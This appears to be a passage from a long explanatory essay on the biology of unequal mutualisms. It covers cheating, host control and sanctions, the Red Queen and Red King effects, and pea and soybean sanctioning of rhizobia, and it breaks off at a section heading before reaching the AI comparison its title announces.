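# How very unequal mutualisms stay stable, and whether the same mechanisms could protect humans beside more powerful AI

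## What a mutualism is and how partners can be unequal

A mutualism is a relationship between two species in which each has higher fitness than it would have without the other. Fitness means success in leaving descendants, so a mutualism requires neither goodwill nor an even split of the gains. Nearly every species takes part in at least one mutualism, according to a review by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), *Asymmetric and uncertain interactions within mutualisms*. Soybeans feed bacteria in their roots and get usable nitrogen back. Fig trees shelter the larvae of the wasps that pollinate them. On coral reefs, small fish pick parasites off much larger ones, some of which eat other small fish.

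The partners in a mutualism are seldom equals, yet much of the older theory assumed that swapping their roles would change nothing important. Wang and colleagues think this assumption held back explanations of how partners settle conflicts over a shared resource and why uncooperative individuals do not take over.

In a mutualism, each partner does better than it would without the other. How well a partner would do without the other is its no-interaction baseline. Suppose that a legume in poor soil sets 60 seeds without root bacteria, 100 with a good strain and 80 with a weak one. The plant still gains from the weak strain. In fertilised soil, the same plant might set 100 seeds unaided but only 80 with the weak strain, which would then be a parasite. Each partner is compared only with its own baseline, so a relationship in which one gains a hundredfold and the other gains one per cent is still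 a mutualism.

### Why selection rewards cheating

In *The evolution of cooperation* (2004), Sachs and colleagues recall Darwin's observation that natural selection cannot favour a trait in one species solely for the benefit of another. Helping a partner must therefore also benefit the helper. Often the benefit is immediate. Groupers and moray eels, for example, catch more when they hunt together, and neither gains by hanging back. Other cases involve what Bshary and Bronstein (2011), in *A General Scheme to Predict Partner Control Mechanisms in Pairwise Cooperative Interactions*, call an investment, which is an act that raises the partner's immediate payoff and lowers the actor's own. An individual cheats when it takes the partner's benefits but gives less in return, and so gains fitness relative to cooperators.

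A model from Foster and Kokko (2006), in *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, makes the arithmetic plain. A host, such as a plant, houses many unrelated strains of a symbiont, the partner that lives in or on it. If the host treats all strains alike, the fitness of one strain is

W = (1 − b) + x·y·a·b̄

where b is what the strain gives (from 0 to 1), b̄ is the average given by all the strains in that host, a is what the host gives, and x and y measure how much each species profits from the other's aid. A strain that gives nothing and gets nothing has a fitness of 1, which is the baseline. Foster and Kokko ran their simulations with x and y both at 5. Let the host give half of what it could, so that a is 0.5 and the shared return is 12.5 times b̄. If every strain gives 0.8, each has a fitness of 10.2. If every strain gives 0.2, each has 3.3. Now put the two kinds in one host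 in equal numbers. The generous strain gets 6.45 and the stingy one 7.05, because both draw the same return and the stingy one has paid less for it.

The strain that gives less therefore spreads, even though every strain does worse in a host full of it. If giving falls to zero, the symbionts end at 1, no better off than alone, and a host that still gives half ends at 0.5, worse off than alone, so the mutualism has become parasitism. This result depends on strains mixing in the same host. If a single strain fills the host, b̄ equals b, and a symbiont loses 1 for each unit it gives but gets back 12.5, so it does better by giving more. This is why biologists care about relatedness among symbionts, the degree to which one symbiont's genes predict those of the others in the same host.

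The arithmetic is much more certain than how often real partners cheat. In *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), Jones and colleagues argued that a partner counts as a cheater only if it out-reproduces its cooperative rivals, then reviewed the literature on several of the best-studied mutualisms. They found many low-quality partners but very little fitness data to show that any of these were cheaters. Some individuals fail by accident, like an insect that happened to pick up no pollen before its next flower, but selection can favor cheating only if offspring inherit the tendency.

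*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability, extinction* simulates trade between plants and the fungi on their roots. Under many conditions in the simulation, no change of strategy could help one side and hurt the other. Several prominent models exclude such conditions because they assume that a partner always gives up something it could have used. Foster and Kokko's term (1 − b) makes the same assumption. Where a partner gives away only a surplus, there may be little to police. Leafcutter ants and their fungus come close to this. The ants bring leaves and remove pathogens, the fungus grows, and the ants eat part of the growth. Bshary and Bronstein point out that a fungus which "cheated" by not growing would mainly harm itself.

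### The ways of being unequal

The stronger, or dominant, partner is the one that can do more to affect the other's survival or reproduction. This strength has several sources, and one partner does not always have all of them.

Size is the most visible inequality. The larger partner is usually the host, which tends to give it control over food and space. But size does little by itself, and the number of partners each side has at once often matters more. A fig tree draws on many wasps, while a wasp inside a fig depends on that fig for all its offspring, so the tree can profit from competition among wasps. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put several wasps into a fig either together or one after another. When the wasps entered together and had to compete for flowers, figs with more seeds also had more young wasps. When they entered in sequence, each wasp exploited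 the flowers more fully, and figs with more young wasps had fewer seeds. In one Chinese population of the fig *Ficus racemosa*, a fig stays open for up to a week if it has received one wasp or none, but closes its entrance if several wasps enter within a few hours.

Symbionts usually have much shorter generation times than their hosts, so they can evolve faster. Partners can also differ in how easily they can leave or replace each other, and one that can do so easily is harder to exploit. Reef fish that range over several cleaning stations can go to another cleaner to have their parasites removed after poor service, but fish with small territories have only the local cleaner. One partner may also control the other's reproduction and so determine which offspring it has.

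Finally, one partner may be able to kill the other. Some ants tend aphids for the sugary honeydew that aphids excrete, but they can also eat the aphids. Bshary and Bronstein argue that such a pair is stable only if the partner able to kill does better by cooperating for as long as the other cooperates. Otherwise, it would kill the other at their first encounter. Eating an aphid gives an ant one meal, while keeping it alive provides honeydew many times.

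These advantages are divided differently in each of six pairs. Rhizobia are nitrogen-fixing bacteria that live in swellings called nodules on soybean roots. *Buchnera* is a bacterium that lives inside aphid cells and makes nutrients missing from the aphid's diet of sap. *Wolbachia*, another bacterium of insect cells, passes from mother to offspring through the egg. It helps some hosts and harms others, so many of its infections are not mutualisms. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that remove parasites from larger "clients". Certain acacias give ants food and hollow thorns to nest in, and the ants drive off browsing animals and insects. Leafcutter ants farm a fungus on cut leaves and feed on it. The entries below are coarse, and each compares the two partners only with each other.

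| Pair | Larger partner | Partners held at once | Faster generations | Ability to leave or replace | Control over the other's reproduction | Ability to kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean and rhizobia | Soybean | Plant: many strains. Bacterium: one plant | Rhizobia | Plant can favour other nodules; rhizobia can live in soil | Mostly the plant, through supplies to nodules | Plant can starve a nodule |
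| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Aphid | Aphid: many cells of one inherited lineage | *Buchnera* | Neither | Both: the aphid transmits the bacteria and breeds poorly without them | Loss of either ruins the other |
| Insect and *Wolbachia* | Insect | Insect: many cells of one or a few strains | *Wolbachia* | Many insects can do without it; it needs living cells | *Wolbachia*, in many hosts | Some strains kill male embryos |
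| Predatory fish and cleaner wrasse | Predatory fish | Cleaner: many clients | Probably the cleaner, by a modest margin | Wide-ranging clients can switch cleaners | Neither | Predatory fish |
| Acacia and ants | Acacia | Tree: usually one colony, sometimes several | Ants | Tree cannot move; the most specialised ants live only on acacias | Partly the tree, through food and nest space | Neither quickly, though a tree without ants may be eaten |
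| Leafcutter ants and fungus | Ant colony | One colony, usually one fungal strain | No clear advantage | Neither easily | Ants, which replant the fungus | Ants can destroy a garden, but starve without one |

### When the advantages point in opposite directions

A rhizobium is weaker than a soybean by most of these measures, but it evolves faster. Thousands of bacterial generations can pass in a few plant generations, so a bacterial trait that evades the plant's defences has time to spread before the plants can evolve a response. Biologists call this advantage of the faster species a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in place.

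The species that evolves more slowly can also have an advantage, called the Red King effect. Suppose a host and a symbiont must divide a benefit, and both get nothing if both demand too much. If the hosts' demands barely change over a century, symbionts that demand too much fail and those that accept less succeed, so the symbionts adapt to the hosts' demands before those demands change. In the models that Wang and colleagues review, changing how unequal the payoffs are or how many partners cooperate can shift the advantage between the slower and the faster species.

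There is little evidence on which effect prevails. Rubin and Moreau reported in 2016 that ants in partnerships with plants had faster-evolving genomes than ants without such partners, particularly in genes for nerves and muscles. In their review, Wang and colleagues count this as evidence for the Red Queen, though they acknowledge that the faster evolution may occur only at the beginning of a partnership. But because the study compared ants only with other ants, it shows that living with a plant speeds up ants' evolution and leaves open whether the ants or the trees gain more from the partnership.

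The table includes other pairs in which the seemingly weaker partner has an advantage. *Wolbachia* is microscopic and cannot live for long outside its host, yet in many species it skews the host's reproduction in its own favour. A client could eat a cleaner wrasse, but the wrasse takes part in more than 2,000 cleaning interactions a day, so losing one client does it little harm. No single ranking by strength can describe pairs like these, so it is safer to ask which advantages each partner has.

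Information affects all six axes. A host may be unable to tell a cheater from a cooperator. A fig tree, for example, mostly responds to whole figs, so if one wasp in a fig has brought pollen, the others escape penalty whether or not they brought any. Symbionts also lack information, because a host's response can depend on what other symbionts did. Wang and colleagues note that hosts do not need to identify cheaters if they put resources where the returns are good. Such a crude rule also harms some individuals that cooperated.

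### Three outcomes for the weaker partner

Whether a weaker partner fares well is three questions, and the answers can differ. One is whether its lineage persists, which can happen despite heavy losses among individuals. Yucca moths pollinate yuccas and lay eggs in the flowers, but a yucca may abort a fruit that received too little pollen, killing every larva inside, including the young of moths that cooperated fully. Yucca moths have still persisted as a lineage.

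A stricter test is whether the weaker partner does better than it would alone. An insect whose *Wolbachia* kills its sons can leave descendants through its daughters for a very long time and still have lower fitness than an uninfected insect. The test is not very useful for a partner that has become wholly dependent. *Buchnera* cannot live outside aphids, so its fitness alone would be zero, and any survival inside them counts as doing better. Comparing it with its free-living ancestor would be more informative, but nobody can measure that ancestor's fitness.

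Partners can also differ in autonomy, the ability to survive, reproduce and disperse without the other's control. Rhizobia keep much of theirs, since they can return to the soil. Cleaner wrasse get food from their clients but breed and move without them. *Buchnera* has no autonomy left, and the leafcutters' fungus has very little, since young queens carry it to new nests. Both are still successful when measured by number of descendants.

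### Four mechanisms

Biologists explain the stability of unequal mutualisms mostly by a few mechanisms. Several are named after human behavior, but none requires thought. When a plant "chooses" or "sanctions" a partner, its growth is responding to what it receives.

Partner choice means selecting partners before or between exchanges and refusing to start or continue a relationship with poor ones. The bobtail squid, which uses luminous bacteria to produce light, has a mucus filter that admits only bacteria able to glow.

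A sanction reduces an existing partner's resources or reproduction in response to poor service. It lowers the poor performer's fitness relative to that of better partners, and it may leave the enforcer no worse off if it saves the enforcer resources. *Sharing the sandbox* describes how plants give less oxygen and fewer nutrients to rhizobia that supply too little nitrogen.

In partner fidelity feedback, two partners stay together, so one that harms the other also harms itself. The damaged partner has less to give, and this happens without any targeted response. When a protective ant colony and an idle one share an acacia, the part of the tree that the protective colony guards grows faster, which gives that colony more food and room.

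It can be hard to tell whether a case is a sanction or mere feedback. In *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues used the theory of employment contracts to distinguish the two. According to the Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), they concluded that the evidence from legumes and yuccas fits feedback better. Other biologists reject this interpretation.

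Vertical transmission passes a symbiont from parent to offspring, as when aphid mothers pass *Buchnera* to the embryos developing inside them. In horizontal transmission, a host acquires its symbiont from the environment or from unrelated hosts. Vertical transmission ties the symbiont's reproduction to the host's, so a symbiont that weakens its host tends to have fewer descendants.

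## Why the host usually does the enforcing

Enforcement is any evolved trait of one party that makes uncooperative behaviour by another less profitable. Partner choice and sanctions are both forms of it. When one organism lives in or on another, the host usually does the enforcing, and the explanation rests on four premises:

1. One host holds many symbionts at once.
2. Those symbionts compete with one another inside it.
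3. The host does better if it favours the more helpful ones.
4. A symbiont cannot display the trait that the host responds to without also giving the help.

If all four hold, selection favours hosts that exert control, and that control favours symbionts that help. None of the four holds everywhere. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* (Sharp and Foster, 2022) works out what each contributes, using equations close to those of Foster and Kokko to model the bacteria that live in animals.

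### Many strains in one host

The model follows hosts and the strains of one bacterial species inside them. A host can provide food, and a strain can help the host by supplying something it needs, such as a vitamin, or by not invading its tissue. Each new host gets most of its bacteria from hosts of the previous generation and about 5 per cent from the environment, where selection has not favoured helping hosts.

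Relatedness among the symbionts, R, is 1 if a single strain fills the host and 0.1 if ten equally common strains share it. It determines how much of the benefit from a strain's help returns to that strain. A symbiont that gives one more unit loses 1 and gets back x·y·a·R, where a is what the host gives and x and y again measure how much each species benefits from the other's aid. Sharp and Foster usually set x and y to 2. If the host gives half of what it could, the symbiont gets back 2 when R is 1, so it gains by helping. When R is 0.1, it gets back 0.2 and loses by helping, because nine tenths of the benefit goes to the other strains, which didn't give the extra unit.

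The same dilution works against symbionts that might discipline a host. If one strain in ten stopped helping a host that gave too little, the host would lose only a tenth of its return. If the host did respond by giving more, the other nine strains would each gain as much as the one that had stopped helping. A host that controls its symbionts, by contrast, keeps the gain for itself.

Some partnerships do not fit the first premise. A plant typically carries several species of mycorrhizal fungi on its roots, and one fungus can connect to several plants, so each side has alternatives. A bumblebee that finds too little nectar may leave the plant and not return, although the bee is neither larger than the plant nor its host. By contrast, a host that contains a single clone has no other symbionts to choose from. Aphids and their inherited *Buchnera* come close to this, and their partnership depends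 mainly on something other than choice.

### Why mutual benefit is not enough

Sharp and Foster then let the bacteria reproduce many times within one host lifetime. A human generation lasts about 30 years, while gut bacteria divide within hours. Helping the host benefits a strain only when a healthier host passes more bacteria on to the next generation of hosts. Until then, the strains inside compete only on growth, and diverting resources to the host slows a strain's growth.

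Even a slight handicap compounds over generations. Suppose a helpful strain and a selfish one start equally common, and the helpful strain leaves 1 per cent fewer descendants in each generation. After 100 generations, the selfish strain outnumbers it by nearly three to one. After 1,000 generations, which bacteria dividing every eight hours would reach within a year, the ratio is more than 20,000 to one.

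In the model, cooperation therefore collapses on both sides, as the strains give less and less until hosts gain nothing by feeding them. Starting with a single strain does not prevent this, since Sharp and Foster assume that mutation and newly arriving bacteria will supply rivals. Estimates of relatedness in the human gut are fairly high, which ought to favour cooperation, but the bacteria go through so many generations that it still collapses. The collapse also occurs across wide ranges of costs and benefits, and for several relationships between a strain's help and the host's gain.

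### What host control changes

Next, Sharp and Foster let hosts evolve control, meaning any mechanism that favors helpful strains over unhelpful ones. Real animals can do this by selectively feeding some bacteria, affecting which ones stick to the gut lining, or using the immune system. In the model, a strain's share of the host's support rises exponentially with the help it gives, and stronger control makes the rise steeper.

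When the earlier host treated equal numbers of a generous strain and a stingy one alike, their fitnesses were 6.45 and 7.05. In Foster and Kokko's version of the equations, if the host chooses with a strength of 1 on their scale of 0 to 3, and choosing does not reduce the total number of symbionts, the generous strain's fitness rises to 9.68 and the stingy strain's falls to 6.00. The host's own fitness rises from 6.75 to 7.74, even after 0.1 is subtracted for choosing.

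Control also lets the host benefit from the bacteria's rapid reproduction, because every bacterial generation is another round of selection for helpfulness. Control evolved only where relatedness was fairly low when the bacteria went through few generations per host lifetime, but at every level of relatedness when they went through many. It also restored cooperation under conditions chosen to resemble the human gut.

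The model is better at explaining how cooperation lasts than how it begins. Sharp and Foster had to start both species with some cooperation, because neither gains by helping a partner that gives nearly nothing. They also started the hosts with some variation in control, since cooperation could otherwise collapse before control took effect.

### Traits that symbionts cannot fake

A host's response depends on some detectable trait that normally goes with being helpful, and a strain could benefit by keeping the trait while helping less. Sharp and Foster represented this with the equation b = γB, where B is how strongly a strain shows the trait, b is how much it helps and γ is the link between them. If γ is fixed at 1, the trait exactly matches the help given. When they allowed γ to evolve, strains soon showed the trait strongly while giving little help. Hosts could no longer pick out the helpful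 strains, so control no longer gave them a net benefit, and both control and cooperation disappeared. Cooperation returned when they restored the link.

They then looked for signs of host control in bacterial genomes. Many bacteria swim with filaments called flagella, which help them stay in a gut but also help them breach its lining, so a host does better with bacteria that lack flagella. Vertebrates have a receptor, TLR5, that binds to flagellin, the protein that makes up the filament, and triggers an immune response. If hosts have exerted control, bacteria that live in animals should have lost their flagella more often than other bacteria.

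Sharp and Foster reconstructed these losses on the evolutionary tree of 3,833 strains, 1,262 of them from hosts, and found that the bacteria from hosts did have a higher rate of loss. They measured the strength of the evidence with log Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models account for the data. Values above 2 count as significant and values above 10 as very strong. The log Bayes factor was 47 for flagella and habitat having evolved together. For a difference in the rate of loss, it was only just above 2 in this collection, but 15 in a second collection of 13,757 kinds of bacteria.

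The other test concerned butyrate, a fatty acid that gut bacteria make and that feeds the cells lining the colon. Hosts were expected to slow the loss of this trait. Bacteria from vertebrates had lost the genes for making butyrate less often than other bacteria, with a log Bayes factor of 36 (33 for mammals alone).

Both results fit host control, though neither observes it directly. Flagella might be less useful in animals for some other reason, but experiments suggest otherwise, since swimming helps bacteria persist in the gut and mice without TLR5 have more flagellin there. The butyrate result is easier to explain without control, because the bacteria that make butyrate need a habitat without oxygen, which would favour them whether or not the host kept the oxygen out. Sharp and Foster count keeping oxygen out as a form of control.

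The best evidence about faking comes from flagellin. Sharp and Foster examined 1,535 strains from 11 species that TLR5 should recognise. At the four positions in the protein that matter most for binding, they found one change, in one strain of *E. coli*. Most mutations in this region stop the flagellum from working properly, so a bacterium can rarely evade the receptor this way and still swim. *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, does both, but it needed a series of further mutations to keep its flagella working. Other bacteria disguise their flagella with sugars or a coat of lipids. The fourth premise is therefore a matter of degree, and control is most secure when a symbiont cannot escape without damaging something it needs.

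### Why control needs some cheaters

Successful control can also undermine itself, as Foster and Kokko found when they let choice and cooperation evolve together. Suppose choice has worked, and every symbiont in the earlier example now gives 0.8. A host that does not choose has a fitness of 10.5, while one that does has 10.4, because choosing still lowers fitness by 0.1 and brings no benefit when all the symbionts give the same amount. Hosts that do not choose spread. Symbionts that give less can then spread too, and finally the hosts stop giving.

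Cooperation could collapse in the simulations even though choice never reduced hosts' fitness by more than 5 per cent. A large enough steady supply of less cooperative symbionts prevented this. With one immigrant in 100,000 symbionts per generation, cooperation collapsed. With one in 10,000, it rose and fell in cycles, and with one in 100, it was stable. Frequent mutations towards giving less also stabilised cooperation. Sharp and Foster's hosts could likewise lose control when no bacteria arrived from outside, and adding dangerous pathogens strengthened selection for control.

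Biologists who study mate choice face a similar puzzle, the lek paradox. If females always prefer the males with the best genes, males should become alike and females should stop benefiting from being choosy. Foster and Kokko suspect that mutualisms are less vulnerable. A host gains nutrients or protection as well as any genetic benefit, so it benefits from choosing even among symbionts that differ only because of their surroundings. Poor partners also seem common in nature. Some rhizobia fix no nitrogen, for example, and a specialised parasite destroys the fungus gardens of ants that neglect them.

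### Which partner takes the larger share

Host control affects which symbionts prosper, but does not determine how host and symbiont divide the gains. In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the slower-evolving species is likely to take a disproportionate share. In a book chapter from the same year, they explain that a slowly evolving species can commit to threats because it cannot change its strategy quickly.

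In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) analyse a game that shows why either the faster-evolving or the slower-evolving species can gain the advantage. Each species can give or hold back. Each does best by holding back while the other gives, so the game has two stable outcomes, in which one species gives and the other exploits it. If both start out mostly giving, selection favours holding back in both. The faster species changes first and the slower one is left giving, which is the Red Queen effect. If both start out mostly holding back, selection favours giving in both. The faster species again changes first, and the slower one can then go on holding back, which is the Red King effect.

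The payoffs determine which outcome each starting point leads to. Gao and colleagues made one species evolve eight times as fast as the other and found that the faster one usually got more. When they added a reward that grew with the number of individuals giving, the advantage moved to the slower species once the reward passed a certain size. A slow host with many fast symbionts tended to get the larger share, but when each symbiont also had several hosts, as mycorrhizal fungi do, the symbionts got more. Even when both species evolved at the same rate, the one with fewer participants in the interaction did better.

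These results apply to infinite, evenly mixed populations. Gao and colleagues cite lichens as a case where the slower partner dominates, and grasses whose fungi reduce their sexual reproduction as a case where the faster one does, but these examples illustrate the model without testing it. The model shows that evolving faster does not reliably give a symbiont bargaining power, especially when it is one of many in a single host.

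### How broad a term enforcement should be

Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) argue in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* that enforcement occurs at every level of life, not only between hosts and their partners. They define enforcement as any action that evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. Cells silence stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the organism's expense, and American fruit flies evolved a way to silence one such element in less than 40 years. Many damaged animal cells destroy themselves before they can become cancerous, and honeybee workers stop one another from reproducing.

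Ågren and colleagues also modelled several of these systems, and enforcement evolved in all of them over a wide range of conditions, though a large loss of fitness to the enforcer could prevent it. They do not claim that enforcement is always the most important mechanism, since kinship, for example, matters greatly in families and multicellular bodies. They add that enforcement reduces the enforcer's fitness less when power is unequal, which helps to explain why hosts so often do it.

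Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted that enforcement is central but thought the term was too broad. They argued that in everyday language enforcement means manipulation by force that benefits the actor at the receiver's expense, and that it is essential to distinguish cooperation induced by harm from cooperation induced by help. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2020) replied that the everyday definition would include predation and parasitism, and that harm and help can have identical effects on evolution. A host can poison the unhelpful bacteria or feed the helpful ones, and either way the helpful ones become more common.

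The reply convincingly explains how cooperation spreads, but the distinction matters a great deal for the symbiont. A strain that gets less food than its rivals may still do better than it would outside the host, while a strain that the host poisons may do far worse. So two hosts could have equally cooperative symbionts but differ greatly in how well those symbionts do compared with living outside the host.

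### How much cheating there is to enforce against

Megan Frederickson argued in 2013 that cheating in mutualisms is rare and that few host traits evolved to punish it. In their review *Cheaters must prosper*, Jones and colleagues found very little evidence that poor partners out-reproduce good ones, which supports the first claim. Steidinger and Bever (2014), in *The Coexistence of Hosts with Different Abilities to Discriminate against Cheater Partners*, hold almost the opposite view, that cheating and discrimination against cheaters are both ubiquitous. Some of this disagreement may be over what counts as cheating, since a strain that gives little can look like a cheater even if it doesn't out-reproduce better partners.

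Enforcement can be important even where cheaters are rare, because, as Ågren and colleagues observe, the most effective enforcement is the hardest to see. In one species of monkey flower, mitochondrial genes that make plants male-sterile rarely show their effects in wild populations because genes in the nucleus suppress them. The effects appear when biologists cross the plant with a related species. But if both the presence and the absence of cheaters count as support for enforcement, the idea cannot be refuted. Comparisons between species are more informative. Fig species that most readily abort fruits their wasps failed to pollinate have wasps that pollinate more often.

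Frederickson's claim about origins is harder to dismiss, because TLR5 helps protect animals from pathogens, which might have been enough to favour it even if no ordinary gut bacterium ever cheated. Weyl and colleagues raised a similar doubt about legumes and yuccas, where they thought ordinary feedback could explain what looks like punishment. But a trait with another use may make cooperation more stable. Control that gives the host a net benefit by preventing disease, or by saving food that a useless partner would consume, persists even when cheaters are scarce, and so avoids the collapse in Foster and Kokko's model.

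### Whom enforcement protects

Whatever its origin, enforcement as Ågren and colleagues define it mathematically reduces the selfishness that the enforcer experiences. They note that a selfish host also benefits from selecting cooperative symbionts, so a host can choose good partners without being cooperative itself.

The more powerful animals can also be the enforcers within a single species. *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders* (2023) describes an experiment on animals whose subordinates help dominant breeders raise young. When the experimenters made subordinates idle, the dominants attacked them more, and the subordinates then worked harder. When the experimenters prevented the attacks, the subordinates did not increase their most demanding form of help.

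In Foster and Kokko's equations, a host's generosity depends on the return on its own giving. A host that gives one more unit loses 1 and gets back x·y·b̄, where b̄ is the average given by its symbionts. With x and y at 5 and symbionts that give 0.8, the return is 20, so the host does best by giving as much as it can. If the host finds another source of whatever the symbionts supply, and x, the value of their help, falls to 0.2, the return drops to 0.8. The host then does best by giving nothing, even if the symbionts help as much as before. It can still control symbionts that stop helping, but this enforcement doesn't protect them from a host that no longer needs their help.

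## How legumes sanction nitrogen-fixing bacteria

Peas, soybeans and other legumes can grow in soil with very little usable nitrogen because bacteria in their roots, called rhizobia, supply it. Most of the air is nitrogen gas, which plants cannot use. Rhizobia turn it into ammonia with an enzyme called nitrogenase, but only inside nodules on the roots. In exchange, the plant feeds them carbon compounds made from the sugars of photosynthesis. The bacteria need oxygen to burn this carbon, but too much oxygen stops nitrogenase from working. A layer of tightly packed cells limits how much oxygen enters the nodule, and the plant controls this limit.

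Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and rhizobia fix far more than they need. In a soybean nodule, they fix enough in less than an hour to double the nitrogen in their own cells. A strain that fixed less could use more of its carbon to reproduce. Because one plant usually houses several strains, it could then outcompete the others, like the stingy strain in the earlier arithmetic.

One bacterium that starts a nodule can have many millions of descendants within a few weeks, and some of them return to the soil when the nodule breaks down. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites an estimate that more than 99 per cent of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules. Release from dying nodules can raise the soil population up to 200-fold. So how plants treat their nodules strongly affects which strains the next plants will meet.

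### Forcing the bacteria to stop

In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested how soybeans respond to cheating by using a single strain of bacteria and changing the air around the roots, because two strains usually differ in many ways besides how much nitrogen they fix. They replaced the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen containing only a trace of nitrogen gas, which by their estimate cut nitrogen fixation to about 1 per cent of normal. Bacteria that would otherwise have cooperated now took the plant's carbon and gave almost nothing back.

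The researchers prevented nitrogen fixation at three scales. In one experiment, whole root systems grew in either ordinary air or an argon mixture that stopped the bacteria from fixing nitrogen. In another, each of 12 plants had half its roots in air and half in the argon mixture. In the third, small chambers enclosed single nodules, so that two nodules of equal size on the same plant got different gases for ten days. At every scale, the bacteria that could fix nitrogen reached larger numbers. Preventing fixation cut the rhizobia's reproductive success by about half. The bacteria that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sand.

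The non-fixing bacteria were probably not short of nitrogen themselves, since Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1 per cent of normal fixation would have let them quadruple in ten days. A shortage of oxygen was more likely. Within 48 hours, the non-fixing nodules contained less oxygen and let less of it in. A carbon shortage would instead have raised the oxygen level inside the nodule, because the bacteria would have used less. The researchers therefore suspected that the plant was restricting oxygen, although they did not show that restoring it would rescue the bacteria.

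### When the nitrogen-fixing bacteria are sterile

The bacteria that fix nitrogen in soybean nodules can reproduce again later, but those in peas, alfalfa and *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa used as a model plant, cannot. In these plants, some of the bacteria in a nodule become bacteroids, swollen cells that fix nitrogen and never live outside the plant again. The plant causes this change, called terminal differentiation. Its nodule cells make a large family of small proteins, the nodule cysteine-rich (NCR) peptides, and deliver them to the bacteria. The peptides stop the bacteria from dividing but not from growing or copying their DNA, and the bacteria's membranes become leaky. Only the bacteria that remain undifferentiated leave descendants.

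In peas and alfalfa, the bacteroids that fix nitrogen are sterile. Starving them has no direct effect on the next generation, so a sanction can favour cooperation only if it also reaches the undifferentiated bacteria in the nodule, which can still reproduce. These are usually clones of the bacteroids, because a single bacterium starts most nodules. In 2011, Oono, Anderson and Denison reported that when bacteroids in these plants failed to fix nitrogen, the plants' response reduced the fitness of the bacteroids' reproductive clonemates.

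### Why plants cannot choose at the entrance

A plant cannot avoid the problem by admitting only rhizobia that fix nitrogen well, because fixation begins only after the nodule has formed, and the plant has no useful evidence before then. Roots release chemicals that prompt compatible rhizobia to make signalling molecules called Nod factors, which make the root form a nodule. Nod factors show that a bacterium is compatible, but a bacterium can lose the ability to fix nitrogen and still make them.

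*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (Westhoek, Field and colleagues, 2017) found that peas could not keep out bacteria that fix no nitrogen, but gave them fewer resources once nodules had formed. The study used pairs of strains that differed only in *nifH*, a gene that the nitrogen-fixing enzyme nitrogenase requires. Several earlier studies had inferred that legumes choose better fixers at entry, but the strains they compared also differed in other genes. Westhoek and colleagues conclude that sanctions are likely to evolve instead of partner choice wherever a partner's quality cannot be assessed until the exchange has begun.

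### When a middling partner is good enough

Strains that fix no nitrogen are rare in fields, while strains that fix it moderately well are common. In 2021, Westhoek and colleagues modelled how a plant should treat a moderately effective strain and then tested the model on peas. When the only alternative was a strain that fixed nothing, nodules containing the moderate strain grew large and healthy. When a better strain was available, nodules containing the moderate strain were small and white. The plants had cut the carbon supply to these nodules before any difference in size appeared, and the nodules later contained fewer living bacteria. The moderate strain had performed the same in both cases, so the plants' response depended on which other strain was available.

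In 2002, West, Kiers and Denison modelled when plants should tolerate less beneficial partners. Suppose that a pea has 40 nodules, some good and the rest middling, and needs as much nitrogen as 20 good ones can supply. A middling nodule supplies 43 per cent as much as a good one. If half the nodules are good, they can meet the whole need, and carbon sent to the others is largely wasted. If only four are good, all 40 together supply as much as 19.5 good nodules, so the plant needs every one.

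Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, tested this by giving peas a good strain and a middling one in ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. Nodules containing the middling strain were larger when it had a larger share of the nodules, and that share accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in their size. They approached but did not reach the size of the good strain's nodules, which stayed much the same at every ratio.

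They also asked which nodules the plant compares. When they divided a pea's roots between two pots and put one strain in each, the middling nodules were as small as when both strains grew in both pots. Having good or bad neighbours close by made no difference, so the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system.

Peas also responded to fairly small differences. Underwood and Poole used three strains that fixed at 100, 67 and 43 per cent of the normal rate. Nodules of the 67 per cent strain shrank when the plant also had the 100 per cent strain, but not when it had the 43 per cent one. Nodules of the 43 per cent strain shrank beside either of the others. How a plant would treat a strain that fixes at, say, 95 per cent is unknown, and evolution might well produce such cheats.

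### Whole nodules and single cells

A poor strain might escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a good one. More than 20 per cent of nodules can contain two strains, but each infected plant cell contains only one, so a plant could in principle sanction the cells separately. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, found no sign that peas do so. In nodules that contained both a good strain and one that fixed no nitrogen, the two strains had about the same number of bacteroids, and the plant cells containing them broke down at the same time.

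The plant sanctioned the mixed nodule as a whole, though less severely than a nodule that fixed no nitrogen. Sharing a nodule is therefore a poor strategy for a non-fixing strain that occupies much of it, because the strain brings the sanction on itself. Sharing also harms the fixing strain. The non-fixing strain had more undifferentiated bacteria than the fixing strain, however, so it may still have gained relative to its companion.

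Other legumes may differ. Studies of *Mimosa pudica*, *Lotus japonicus* and *Acmispon strigosus* have found that cells containing a poor strain age early, but a study of soybean found no metabolic difference between cells with fixing and non-fixing bacteria. Underwood and colleagues point out that none of these species has terminally differentiated bacteroids. Peas do, so sanctioning single cells in peas would mostly kill bacteria that were already sterile.

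Their counts also show that sanctions take weeks to work. At 28 days, sanctioned nodules had fewer bacteroids, and their undifferentiated bacteria were smaller, a sign of starvation. But sanctioned nodules had no fewer undifferentiated bacteria than other nodules, and nodules that fixed nothing had many more. Earlier work from the same laboratory found that the number of undifferentiated bacteria had collapsed by day 56. Nodule size, which Underwood and Poole measured, is therefore a good guide to the carbon a nodule receives but a less direct guide to how many descendants its bacteria leave.

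### Less carbon and more defence

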